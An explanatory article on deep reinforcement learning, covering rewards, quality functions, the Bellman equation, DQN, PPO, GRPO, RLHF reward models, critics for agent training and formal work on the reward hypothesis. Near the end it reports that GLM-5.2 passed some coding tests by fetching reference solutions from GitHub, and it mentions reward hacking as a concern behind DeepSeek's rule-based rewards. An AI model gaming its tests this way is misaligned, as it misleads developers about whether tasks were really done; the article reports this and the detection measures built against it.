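# Reward and quality functions in deep reinforcement learning, and whether they capture what designers want in the long run

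## What are the reward, the quality function and the long run in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act by trial and error. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and training changes the system so that its actions bring more reward over time. In deep reinforcement learning, neural networks with many layers store what the system has learned. The approach has produced programs that play Atari video games, and AI companies use it to make large language models answer in ways that people prefer.

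The intended objective is what the designer wants the system to achieve, such as a tidy office or a won game. The system never receives this objective directly. It receives rewards, and learns from them a quantity called Q, which estimates how much reward each available action will eventually lead to. Both the rewards and Q stand in for the intended objective, but how well they do so can vary, especially when an action's consequences take a long time to appear.

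### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning problems are usually modelled as Markov decision processes, a framework taken from optimal control theory. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, divides the world into an agent, which learns and decides, and an environment, which is everything else. At each time step, the agent observes a state s, the information it bases its choice on, and picks an action a. The environment responds with a reward r, always a single number, and a new state s′, and this response may involve chance.

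One of the chapter's examples is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the charge is low, go back to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs out, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3. The state leaves out almost everything about the office, but it only has to include whatever in the past makes a difference to the future. This requirement is called the Markov property.

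Sutton and Barto treat the reward as part of the environment, even if a circuit inside the robot computes it. The reward defines the task, so they argue that the agent must not be able to change it at will. They also warn that the rewards must truly indicate what the designer wants done, since the agent learns to maximise only the rewards. Whether a stream of numbers can express every goal is a separate question. Researchers usually assume that it can, and call this assumption the reward hypothesis.

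A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. It may always choose the same action in a given state, or it may give each action a probability, π(a|s). In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is usually a neural network or a rule that picks the action that a network scores highest.

### From reward to quality

A reward covers one step. To compare courses of action, one needs a total, and the total from step t onward is the return:

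Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward for the action at step t, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for every step of delay. With γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and with γ = 1 all rewards count equally. If the rewards are bounded, a γ below 1 also keeps the sum finite in a task that never ends. For example, a reward of 1 at every step gives a discounted sum of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

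Since chance may enter both the environment and the policy, the same action can lead to different returns on different occasions. Three further quantities average over that variation. The value function V is the expected return from a state when the agent follows a given policy. The quality function Q is the expected return when the agent first takes a particular action in that state and follows the policy afterwards. The advantage is the difference between them, or how much better an action is than what the policy would do on average. In symbols, with E for the average:

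V_π(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

Q_π(s,a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

Adv_π(s,a) = Q_π(s,a) − V_π(s)

The subscript matters because an action's quality depends on what the agent does afterwards. A good opening move is worth little to a player who blunders on the next turn.

Q usually stands for "quality", as in IEEE's explainer *Q-learning*. The lecture notes *Machine Learning* (2025) refer to the quality of a state and action, while Sutton and Barto's textbook uses the term "action value". The word "quality" can mislead, because a high Q means that much reward will follow, which is good only to the extent that the reward tracks something worth having.

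The reward r is the primitive quantity because the designer supplies it (and chooses γ), and Q can then be calculated once the environment and the policy are fixed. The reward specifies what is wanted for its own sake, and Q also accounts for what is useful for getting it. For example, in *Reward Learning*, a lecture from a Stanford course, Van Roy (2025) gives a won chess position a reward of 1, a lost one −1 and every other position 0. The reward doesn't depend on the queen, but a player should still protect the queen because losing it makes defeat more likely, and Q reflects this.

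### The Bellman equation

Of all the possible policies, at least one does as well as any other from every state, if the process has finitely many states and actions. Its quality function, written Q*, gives the highest expected return that the agent can obtain after taking action a in state s. One can derive a formula for it in a single step. The return splits into the reward at hand and the discounted return from the next step:

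Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁

Suppose the agent takes a, receives r and arrives in s′. If it acts as well as possible from there on, it will pick the action a′ with the highest Q* in s′, and it can expect max Q*(s′,a′) from then on. Putting this in place of Gₜ₊₁ and averaging over the rewards and next states that the environment might produce gives

Q*(s,a) = E[r + γ max Q*(s′,a′)]

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. At the end of a task nothing more follows, and the second term is zero.

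This is the Bellman equation for the best Q, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. Q* appears on both sides, but the equation still determines it, because for a finite process with γ below 1 only one function satisfies the equation in every state. Murphy (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, that this reduces a quantity defined by infinitely many future rewards to a relation between one step and the next.

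Bellman's methods required knowing the whole process beforehand. In *Turing Award 2025*, the computer scientist Chris Watkins, who invented Q-learning, describes how he came to drop that requirement. On a flight home from a workshop in 1987, he read a paper by Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson on a program that learned to balance a pole. He looked for a theory that would explain why the program worked, and found one in a 1962 textbook on dynamic programming. He then asked what would happen if a small animal lived inside such a process and met one state at a time, without knowing the structure of the process. His answer, in his 1989 thesis, was to keep an estimate of Q and correct it after each step using the Bellman equation. The training losses of deep Q-learning grew out of that idea.

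### A worked example

In a simple example, a corridor has three places, A, B and C. At A, the agent can pick up 1 point and stop, or walk on to B. From B it can only walk to C, where it collects 10 points and the task ends. Walking earns nothing, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

| State | Action | Reward r | What follows | Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | collect | 10 | the end | 10 |
| B | walk | 0 | C | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
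| A | walk | 0 | B | 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 |
| A | take the point | 1 | the end | 1 |

The calculation works backwards from C. Each line depends only on the one above it, except the last, which depends on no other line. Adding up the return directly gives the same value for walking at A: 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. At A, an agent that compared only immediate rewards would take the point, because 1 is more than 0, but an agent that compares Q* walks, because 8.1 is more than 1.

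If a half-trained agent tosses a coin at A to decide between walking and taking the point, the value of A is the average of 8.1 and 1, or 4.55. Walking then has an advantage of +3.55 and taking the point an advantage of −3.55. These average to zero, as advantages always do over a policy's own choices. Under the best policy, which always walks, the value of A rises to 8.1, so walking no longer has an advantage.

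*Value Functions* (Van Roy, 2025), another lecture from the Stanford course, shows how this property of Q* turns a decision over many steps into a decision over one. Its example is a queue with room for twenty waiting customers. Fast service costs 30 per step and slow service costs nothing. Each waiting customer costs 1 per step, and a customer who finds the queue full leaves, at a cost of 500. Slow service is always better if only the current step's cost counts. But with γ at 0.99, the best policy is to serve slowly with up to 12 customers waiting and fast with more than 12. It switches well before the queue is full because Q* accounts for the risk of losing customers later.

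Even a rough estimate of long-run quality can be useful. Van Roy describes a program for a version of solitaire in which the player can see every card. Its first policy chose moves by their points in the Microsoft Windows scoring system. The improved policy tried each possible move in simulation, played the game out to the end, and preferred moves that led to a win. Each improved policy then served as the simulated player for the next. After several rounds, the program won about 70% of games, compared with 36.6% for a prominent mathematician who had spent years on the game.

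### What stands in for what

For most problems of interest nobody can compute Q* exactly. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, and Sutton and Barto reckon that solving its Bellman equation would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of their day. So a network learns an approximation from experience, and the system acts on that. By then, the designer's aim has passed through a chain of substitutions:

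intended objective → reward r → discounted return → exact Q → learned Q → trained policy

Each arrow is a place where something can go missing:

- From the intended objective to the reward, the designer may leave out or misstate something that matters, which Van Roy considers difficult and perhaps impossible to avoid in complex domains.
- From the reward to the discounted return, late rewards lose weight, a bias in the objective that, according to *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), practitioners often accept because it helps training to converge.
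- From the discounted return to the exact Q, an average replaces a range of outcomes, so that a certain 9 points and a coin toss between 0 and 18 receive the same score.
- From the exact Q to the learned Q, errors of estimation creep in, above all for states and actions that the system has seldom met.
- From the learned Q to the trained policy, an error that looks small on paper can put the wrong action on top.

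Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly to raise the return, rather than deriving it from a learned quality function. Many of them still learn V or the advantage to stabilize training.

The last arrow deserves a number, because it is easy to assume that a more accurate Q must mean better decisions. *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey by Kaiwen Wang and colleagues at Cornell, warns that a low average squared error may translate only loosely into good choices. In the corridor, the two actions at A lie 7.1 apart, and a network could misjudge each of them by 3 points without ever choosing wrongly. If the point at A were worth 8 instead of 1, the gap would be 0.1, and two errors of 0.06 in opposite directions would be enough to reverse the choice. (Such a mistake would also cost little, at least by the measure of the return.)

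Accuracy later in the chain cannot repair losses early in it. If collecting at C damages something that the designer cares about but the reward leaves out, 8.1 is still the correct Q* for walking at A. Only a measure from outside the chain can reveal the fault. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Krakovna, Ortega and colleagues, 2017) builds such a measure into a set of small test environments. Each has a performance function, hidden from the agent, that scores the behaviour the designers want. The paper calls it a specification problem when this function differs from the reward the agent observes, and a robustness problem when the two agree but it is still hard to get the agent to do well. Designers rarely have such a score outside test environments.

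### Three meanings of "long run"

People who ask whether Q captures the long run may have quite different stretches of time in mind.

In the nearest sense, the long run is the later part of an episode. An episode is a run with a definite end, such as a game of chess or one trip down the corridor. When the agent stands at A, the 10 points at C are long-run in this sense. Q exists to account for such later rewards, and the open questions are how heavily to discount them and how well a network can predict them.

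Other tasks, such as controlling a chemical plant, have no end, so a plain sum of rewards could grow without limit. Designers then either discount rewards or maximise the average reward per step, and the best action may depend on which they choose. Suppose that the agent returns to A each time it finishes in the corridor, and that the point there is worth 4. On a single trip, walking is still better, with a discounted reward of 8.1 against 4. Over an endless series of trips, taking the 4 points is better, because it earns 4 per step, while walking earns 10 points every three steps, or about 3.3 per step.

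"Long run" can also mean the time after the training feedback has ended. By convention, every reward after the end of an episode is zero, so whatever happens later adds nothing to Q. For a chatbot, the episode may be a single conversation, and if a user acts on its advice a month later, that happens outside the episode. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) notes that developers typically train and evaluate agents on episodes of finite length, then often expect them to work continuously or repeatedly in the world. A trained agent may then be placed in a corridor where someone has moved the 10 points, with no further reward to correct its estimates. Raising γ does not help here, because γ only changes the weight of rewards the agent receives.

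## How is the training loss built from the reward and the quality function?

A neural network learns by lowering a loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from their targets. After each batch of data, gradient descent calculates how the loss would change with each of the network's weights, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. For an image classifier, the targets are the correct labels. Nobody has a list of correct Q-values for an Atari game, so a reinforcement learning program has to make its own targets from the rewards it has received and its current Q-value estimates.

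### The deep Q-network loss

DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen, and its loss is the usual starting point. The network takes in a state and outputs an estimate of Q for each available action. Training works on single steps that the agent has already taken. If the agent took action a in state s, received reward r and arrived in state s′, the loss for that step is

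L(w) = (r + γ max Q(s′,a′; w⁻) − Q(s,a; w))²

The network's current weights are w, an older copy of them is w⁻, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The first two terms form the bootstrapped target, which is the observed reward plus the network's own estimate of future reward. This is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for a single observed step, with the network's estimate in place of the unknown Q*. The loss squares the temporal-difference (TD) error, which is the target minus the current estimate Q(s,a; w). For the last step of an episode, the target is r alone.

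The steps come from a replay buffer, which stores each step's state, action, reward and next state, and whether the episode ended there. DQN draws 32 of them at random for each update. Successive frames of a game look almost the same, so a network trained on them in order would keep adjusting to whatever was on the screen. Random draws mix early and late parts of many games, and the program can use each step more than once. Old steps stay useful after the policy changes because the target uses the action with the highest estimated value in the next state, regardless of which action the agent took there. The agent also takes some actions at random, so that the buffer includes actions to which the network currently assigns low values.

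The older weights w⁻ belong to the target network, a frozen copy whose weights the program periodically replaces with the current ones. Without this copy, the target would shift with every update. Neighbouring states give the network similar inputs, so raising the estimate for s tends to raise the estimate for s′, and the target could keep rising as the estimate moves toward it.

The program also treats the whole target as a constant when it computes the gradient, so an update changes Q(s,a; w) to fit the target and never the reverse. Suppose that in the corridor from the previous section, the network outputs 2 for walking at A and 5 for walking at B. Walking at A earns nothing, so the target is 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The TD error is 2.5 and the loss is 6.25. Gradient descent raises the estimate at A towards 4.5. If the gradient also flowed through the target, the program could also reduce the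 error by lowering the estimate at B. With a step size of 0.1 applied directly to the two estimates, A would rise from 2 to 2.5, but B would fall from 5 to 4.55, away from its correct value of 9.

The correct value for walking at A is 8.1, so the true error there is 6.1, but the loss reflects only 2.5 of that. The rest comes from the error in the estimate at B, which this update cannot correct. The correction has to start at C, where the episode ends and the target contains no estimate. Once the network has learned 10 for C and the program has refreshed the target network, the target at B becomes 9. After another refresh, the target at A becomes 8.1. In a table of separate estimates, a reward's effect moves back one step per refresh, so a reward a hundred steps away needs about a hundred refreshes to affect the estimate at the start.

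The reward r is the only term in the loss that comes from outside the network, apart from the discount factor, which is a constant, and the states and actions, which select the outputs to compare. If the buffer held only the two walking steps, the loss would be zero for a network that output 100 at C, 90 at B and 81 at A, and also for one that output zero everywhere. Only the 10 points at C rule out these outputs.

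Squared error is not always the best loss. *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning* compares it with binary cross-entropy, a loss more common in classification. With squared error, the upper bound on the gap between the learned policy and the best one shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples. With cross-entropy, it shrinks in proportion to 1/n if the best policy incurs almost no penalty, so a hundred times more data reduces the bound by a factor of 100 instead of 10. Switching to cross-entropy helps the network learn more from the rewards without changing the rewards themselves.

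### Separate networks for acting and judging

DQN finds the best action by comparing its outputs for every action. This works for a joystick with a few positions, but not for a robot's motor, which can take any setting in a range. Actor-critic methods therefore train a policy network, the actor, alongside a critic that estimates Q or V.

In one family of these methods, the actor learns to choose whatever the critic scores highly. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) is a standard example. Its critic has a loss much like DQN's, except that the actor's choice in s′ replaces the maximum. The actor's loss is

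L(θ) = −Q(s, π_θ(s))

where θ stands for the actor's weights and π_θ(s) is the action it outputs. The gradient passes through the critic, which shows how the score would change if the action changed slightly, and then into the actor's weights. The reward doesn't appear in this loss at all. If the actor sets a motor to 1 and the critic's estimate is higher at 2, the update raises the setting, even if the environment in fact pays most at 1. Only when the agent tries the higher settings and collects poor rewards can the critic's loss correct the mistake. Soft actor-critic, a later relative, adds a bonus for keeping the choice of action varied.

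The second family keeps closer to what happened. It makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse:

L(θ) = −Â log π_θ(a|s)

The policy's loss includes an estimate of the advantage. In *Le Critique*, a paper on critics for language models, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) describe this estimate as a fixed multiplier, so no gradient flows through it, just as none flows through DQN's target. The critic usually estimates V and has its own squared-error loss.

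How much a wrong critic matters depends on how the advantage uses it. For the half-trained agent that tosses a coin at A, the correct advantages were +3.55 for walking and −3.55 for taking the point. If the critic wrongly values A at 9 instead of 4.55, they become −0.9 and −8. Both actions now look bad, but the update pushes much harder against taking the point, and since the two probabilities must add up to one, walking becomes more likely. Averaged over many coin tosses, the policy changes exactly as it would with the correct value. As Venkatraman and colleagues note, a poor baseline of this kind adds noise to the gradient but doesn't bias it.

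That holds only if the advantage uses the full observed return. A program can instead use the reward from one step plus the critic's estimate of the rest, which gives an advantage of r + γV(s′) − V(s). Suppose the critic correctly values A at 4.55 but wrongly values B at 1. Walking then gets an advantage of 0.9 − 4.55 = −3.65, slightly worse than the −3.55 for taking the point, so the critic's error makes training favour taking the point instead of walking.

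Most programs mix the two. In generalized advantage estimation (GAE), a number λ between 0 and 1 sets how far the estimate relies on observed rewards before the critic takes over: at 0 it uses one step, and at 1 the full return. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the best-known method of this family, combines GAE with a limit on each update. It replaces log π with the ratio ρ between the action's new probability and its probability when the agent took it, and maximises

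min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â)

where "clip" holds ρ within the stated range. With ε at 0.2, an action with a positive advantage brings no further gain once it has become 20% more likely. The advantage comes from only a sample of behaviour under the old policy, so it is a poor guide to large changes.

### Rewards for language models

In a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action is the next token (a word or part of a word). The reward usually comes once, at the end of the answer. According to *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026), language-model training commonly sets γ to 1, so the reward counts in full for every token.

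Where does that score come from? Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model, a second network that reads the prompt x and the whole answer y and outputs a number R(x,y). To train it, people compare pairs of answers, and the loss for each pair is

L = −log σ(R(x, better answer) − R(x, worse answer))

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer's lead grows. Only the difference counts, so adding 5 to every answer's score would change nothing. The designer then freezes the reward model and trains the language model to maximise, on average over its own answers,

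R(x,y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

The second term penalizes the model for drifting away from π_ref, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. The logarithm, averaged over the model's answers, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If β is 0.1 and training has made an answer 20 times as likely as under π_ref, the penalty lowers its score by 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3.

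The policy that exactly maximises this objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(R/β), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. If two answers were equally likely at the start and their scores differ by 1, the higher-scored answer ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.1. Designers include the penalty because the reward model was trained on comparisons of a limited range of answers, and its scores are less reliable outside that range. Choosing a smaller β in effect means trusting the reward model more, relative to the starting model.

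In RLHF, r comes from a reward model, a network trained on past human comparisons, rather than from the environment as in the corridor example. PPO added a critic, typically a copy of the language model that outputs one number instead of text. A full RLHF setup could therefore hold four large networks in memory: the policy, its frozen starting copy, the reward model and the critic.

For some tasks, a program can check the answer, so no reward model is needed. The program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, or run tests on a change to software. The Chinese company DeepSeek used such rewards to train R1-Zero, a reasoning model it reported in January 2025, with one rule for accuracy and another for the format of the answer. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project from DeepSeek's own reports, says the developers chose rules because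 they found that a neural reward model might be open to reward hacking in large-scale training, meaning that the policy would find ways to score well that the designers would reject. They also tried rewarding individual steps of reasoning but gave it up, partly because it was hard to define a step and to judge whether it was correct.

### Comparing answers with one another

DeepSeek also did without the critic. Its method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model answer the same prompt several times and compares the rewards within the group. The advantage of answer i is

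Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose four answers to a mathematics problem earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, so the update makes all the tokens of the first and fourth answers more likely and all those of the second and third less likely. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) points out that GRPO keeps PPO's clipped update and differs only in how it constructs the advantage.

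GRPO uses no network to estimate Q or V. The group mean replaces a critic only at the start of the answer, where it gives a rough estimate of how well the model does on that prompt. After that, GRPO has no estimate of how well the answer is going. If the second answer was sound for twenty lines and then made an arithmetic error, the sound lines get −1 along with the error. If the fourth reached the right result through two errors that cancelled out, both errors get +1. Over many groups, these misattributions should tend to average out because sound lines appear more often in answers that succeed, but this takes many answers, and more as the answers get longer.

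Dividing by the standard deviation gives a rare success a stronger push than a common one. If only one of the four answers had succeeded, its advantage would have been +1.73 and the others' −0.58. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits this division, which would give the original group advantages of +0.5 and −0.5. In either version, the model learns nothing from a group whose answers all earn the same reward.

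The table sets out where the two quantities enter each policy's training.

| Method | Reward r | Learned Q or V |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | in the target | in the target, and as the estimate that training corrects |
| DDPG actor | only by way of the critic | the whole loss |
| PPO actor | in the advantage | in the advantage, as a baseline and, if λ is below 1, as a forecast |
| GRPO | in the advantage, relative to the group | absent |

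### Are critics coming back?

After DeepSeek-R1, developers of open models largely abandoned critics. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) list the usual reasons: critics take up memory, complicate the software and often give poor estimates. GRPO spread from mathematics to agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. In June 2026, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* described GRPO as "rapidly becoming the standard for agentic training", and it remained in use that autumn. The coding agent in *AutoCompact* (2026) receives a single pass-or-fail reward from software tests. GRPO applies the resulting advantage to everything the agent wrote, including its decisions to condense its own notes and the summaries themselves.

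Agent runs can take hours, which exposes two weaknesses of comparing runs within a group. First, every token in a run gets the same score, however many decisions the agent made along the way. Second, a group is complete only when its slowest run has finished, and the model may have been updated since it produced the fastest one.

In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) brought back the critic for these reasons. Their method, SAO, makes one attempt per prompt and trains on it as soon as it ends. To keep the critic accurate, they train it beforehand on a large body of data and update it twice for every update of the policy. The method also skips text that came from the environment, such as the output of a command, since the model didn't generate those tokens. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, SAO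 raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score from 23.0% to 29.8%, while an improved form of GRPO raised it to 27.0%. Replacing the critic with a running average of each prompt's last eight rewards gave markedly weaker results.

The Chinese company Z.ai used SAO in training GLM-5.2, an open-weight model of about 750 billion parameters. The company had trained its earlier models with GRPO. The news article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that the team switched to PPO with a critic because GLM-5.2's tasks ran so long that they had to cut individual attempts into pieces, which they couldn't easily average across a group. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a smaller open model for office work, describes a final training stage that follows the same approach.

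The drift penalty also varies. Occamy's developers set it to zero in that stage, whereas *Pushing the Error Frontier* (2026), which trains agents with GRPO, uses a small coefficient of 0.01. A designer who can check results directly has less need to keep the model close to its starting point, though the check may still miss some problems.

Critics do not outperform group comparisons on every task or at every stage of training. In *Li²SAO* (2026), a reproduction of SAO without the pretrained critic did better than GRPO on agent tasks with many turns but worse on reasoning problems with a single answer. It also lagged well behind GRPO early in training, while the critic was still poor. *Li²SAO* therefore starts with group comparisons and moves to the critic once the critic has learned enough.

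Wei and colleagues offer the most systematic comparison, with more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them on language models. They distinguish two kinds of error in an estimated gradient, noise and bias. GRPO's gradient is noisy but points in the right direction on average. A critic reduces the noise, but if the program relies on its forecasts, it also adds bias, which makes the gradient wrong even on average. Larger batches average out noise but don't reduce bias, so critics should help most when batches are small. The results largely matched this prediction. On command-line tasks, PPO led GRPO by up to 5.9 percentage points with batches of 128 and 512 attempts, and the two methods tied at 2,048.

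Critics were more useful in longer tasks. In Pendulum, a simple control problem, when episodes lasted 5 actions, GRPO needed only 4 attempts per batch to overtake a version of PPO that relied heavily on its critic. It needed 256 attempts per batch when episodes lasted 25 actions, and 65,536 when they lasted 200. Batch size also affected which method needed less computing. On the command-line tasks, when both methods used small batches, PPO reached the same accuracy as GRPO with 91 hours of graphics-processor time, compared with 342 for GRPO. At the largest batch size, however, GRPO needed 18 to 29% less computing than PPO.

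Hou and colleagues obtained their gains with batches of 128, a size at which Wei and colleagues would expect a critic to help. The comparison by Wei and colleagues may somewhat overstate the benefit of critics, because their critics had access to material hidden from the policy, such as the tests that would grade the task, while GRPO had no equivalent. The command-line results also rest on one training run per setting.

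Giving the critic such hidden material is increasingly common, and it is legitimate because the critic is needed only during training. Venkatraman and colleagues got their largest improvement on Sudoku, where the critic could see the solved grid. Without the solution, a critic has to work out much of the puzzle before it can estimate whether a half-filled grid will succeed.

Some methods assign finer credit without a critic. *TRCA* (2026) describes two of them. GiGPO compares the actions that different runs took in the same state, and GraphGPO joins runs into a graph and scores each step by how it relates to a successful end.

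In long tasks, the renewed use of critics makes the policy's learning depend more on learned estimates, and how much more depends on λ. With λ fixed at 0.99 and a thousand tokens still to come, the full observed return has a weight of about 0.00004 in the advantage, and nearly all the rest comes from the critic's forecasts. SAO and several related methods therefore raise λ for longer answers. At the setting Hou and colleagues use, the observed return has a weight of about one half even for the first token.

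### What follows from a low loss

In DQN, a low loss means that the network's estimates agree with targets that the network helped to make. In the corridor, raising the estimate at A from 2 to 4.5 would bring the loss for that step to zero, but the estimate would still be 3.6 below the true value.

Qi and colleagues ran into this when they trained a small language model on 1,460 mathematics problems. The model could already solve these problems, so any failure to reach nearly full marks would point to a fault in the training method. With λ at 0.99 for the critic's targets, the critic soon accounted for almost all the variation in those targets, normally a sign of an excellent fit, but training remained unstable. The targets contained the critic's own earlier estimates, which were easy to predict whether or not they were right. Training became steadier and faster when the critic had to predict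 the final reward instead.

The policy's loss is even less informative about whether the model is improving. In GRPO, when all four attempts in a group fail, or all four succeed, every advantage is zero, and so is the loss, leaving aside any drift penalty. Developers follow the average reward instead.

A high average reward shows only that the model does well on the test the designer wrote. GLM-5.2 could pass some of its coding tests by fetching the reference solution from GitHub, and it cheated in ways like this more often than its predecessor. Each such run earned full reward, so a critic that predicted full reward would have had zero loss. To catch these runs, Z.ai's team wrote rules that flagged suspicious commands and had a separate language model judge whether each one bypassed the task. If it did, the system returned dummy data instead of the solution, and training continued.

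## Can a stream of reward numbers express what a designer wants?

GLM-5.2's coding tests gave full marks for copied solutions. A designer can easily imagine a reward that would not, but some aims may have no matching reward, however long a designer looks for one. Richard Sutton proposed in 2004 that every aim has a matching reward. His reward hypothesis, as Taha quotes it in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives.

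The hypothesis is about what rewards can express. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) made a different claim, that maximising reward is enough to produce most or all of the abilities that researchers study as intelligence. Either claim could be true without the other. A reward might express a goal perfectly even though no learner manages to maximise it, and an agent might become intelligent by maximising a reward that doesn't express anyone's goal.

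### Goals as rankings

Sutton's wording is too loose to prove or refute. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) makes it precise by treating a goal as a ranking of histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. Since chance may affect which history occurs, the ranking must also cover gambles, such as an even chance of one history or another. A designer prefers policy A to policy B if, from some step onward, A's gamble over histories always ranks higher than B's. A reward expresses the goal if it ranks all policies in the same order as the designer does.

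Four conditions on such rankings come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of choice under uncertainty. With an apple, a banana and some chocolate in place of histories, they are:

- **Completeness.** For any two options, the designer prefers one or finds them equally good. Liking apples and bananas equally is fine, but having no view on how they compare is not.
- **Transitivity.** Someone who prefers the apple to the banana, and the banana to the chocolate, must prefer the apple to the chocolate.
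- **Independence.** Mixing the same third option into both sides leaves the preference unchanged. Someone who prefers the apple to the banana must also prefer a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to an identical coin that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails.
- **Continuity.** If the banana ranks between the other two, there must be some bias of the coin at which a toss for the apple or the chocolate is exactly as good as a banana for certain.

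A ranking of gambles meets all four conditions exactly when we can assign each history h a number u(h), called its utility, so that higher-ranked gambles have higher expected utility. Only the scale and zero point of u are arbitrary, as with temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

A designer can convert utilities into rewards by making the reward for each step equal to the change it causes in the utility of the history so far. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But the right reward for a step may depend on everything that happened before it. Suppose one cup of coffee has a utility of 1, and a second, unwanted cup brings the total back to 0. The reward for pouring a cup must be +1 the first time and −1 the second, which is impossible if the reward depends only on the act of pouring.

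### When the latest step is enough

Standard algorithms use a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. Bowling and colleagues worked out the extra condition that this requires and called it temporal γ-indifference. Write t for a single step and t·A for that step followed by the future A. In terms of utilities, the condition is that putting t in front of two futures multiplies the gap between them by a factor γ(t), from 0 to 1, whatever the futures are:

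u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)(u(A) − u(B))

If futures A and B are worth 10 and 4, and the factor is 0.9, the step shrinks the gap between them from 6 to 5.4. The same step must then shrink a gap of 2 between two other futures to 1.8.

The original statement of the axiom uses only preferences between gambles. When γ(t) is 1, it requires the designer to be indifferent between an even chance of "t then A" or "B" and an even chance of "t then B" or "A". The step t and the futures A and B each have the same probability in both gambles, so the gambles differ only in which future t delays.

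The coffee example violates this condition. At the start, pouring a cup is better than doing nothing by 1, but after one cup it is worse by 1, so the factor would have to be −1.

The main theorem is that a ranking meets all five conditions if and only if there are a Markov reward r and a discount γ(t) such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

To derive the formula, let A be any history h and B the empty history, which has a utility of 0. The gap equation becomes u(t·h) − u(t) = γ(t)u(h). Writing r(t) for u(t), the utility of the step on its own, gives u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h). This is the usual recursion for the return, except that the discount may vary from step to step. Most designers fix a single γ, which is a stronger assumption. Bowling and colleagues have also formalised the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

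The reward hypothesis therefore holds for goals that meet the five conditions, and fails for Markov rewards if a goal breaks any of them. It is still an open question how many of designers' goals break at least one condition.

### Aims that no Markov reward captures

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that, for some tasks, no Markov reward captures what the designer wants. In their setting, the designer defines a task by sorting the possible policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A reward captures the task if every acceptable policy has a higher expected return from the start than every unacceptable one.

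One of their examples has two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it takes a different action in each state. For instance, a robot might move back and forth between a left and a right room and set the lamp in each to red or blue. The designer wants the colours to differ and doesn't care which room gets which. Rewarding red on the left and blue on the right gives that combination the highest score, but it gives the reverse, which is equally acceptable, the lowest.

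No other choice of rewards works either. Each policy's return is the sum of what its left-hand and right-hand choices earn. Between them, the two acceptable policies choose red and blue once each on the left and once each on the right. The two unacceptable policies do too, so both pairs have the same total return. At least one unacceptable policy must therefore earn at least as much as one of the acceptable policies.

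The task "always move in the same direction" on a grid also has no matching reward, for a similar reason. Abel and colleagues tested how often this happens in small environments, most with four states and three actions. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, and in nearly every setting some sets had no matching reward. The share of sets without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike.

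In another, less troubling counterexample, the designer accepts one policy and rejects another that differs only in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues rule this out because the two policies produce identical histories, and a designer loses little by treating them as equal.

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) examine aims that designers more often have. They concede that a suitable reward always exists if the designer wants one particular policy that always takes the same action in a given state. The reward can be 1 whenever the agent's action matches that policy and 0 otherwise. But training seldom finds the best policy in a complex environment, so they also require the reward to rank all policies correctly, including the mediocre ones that training might produce.

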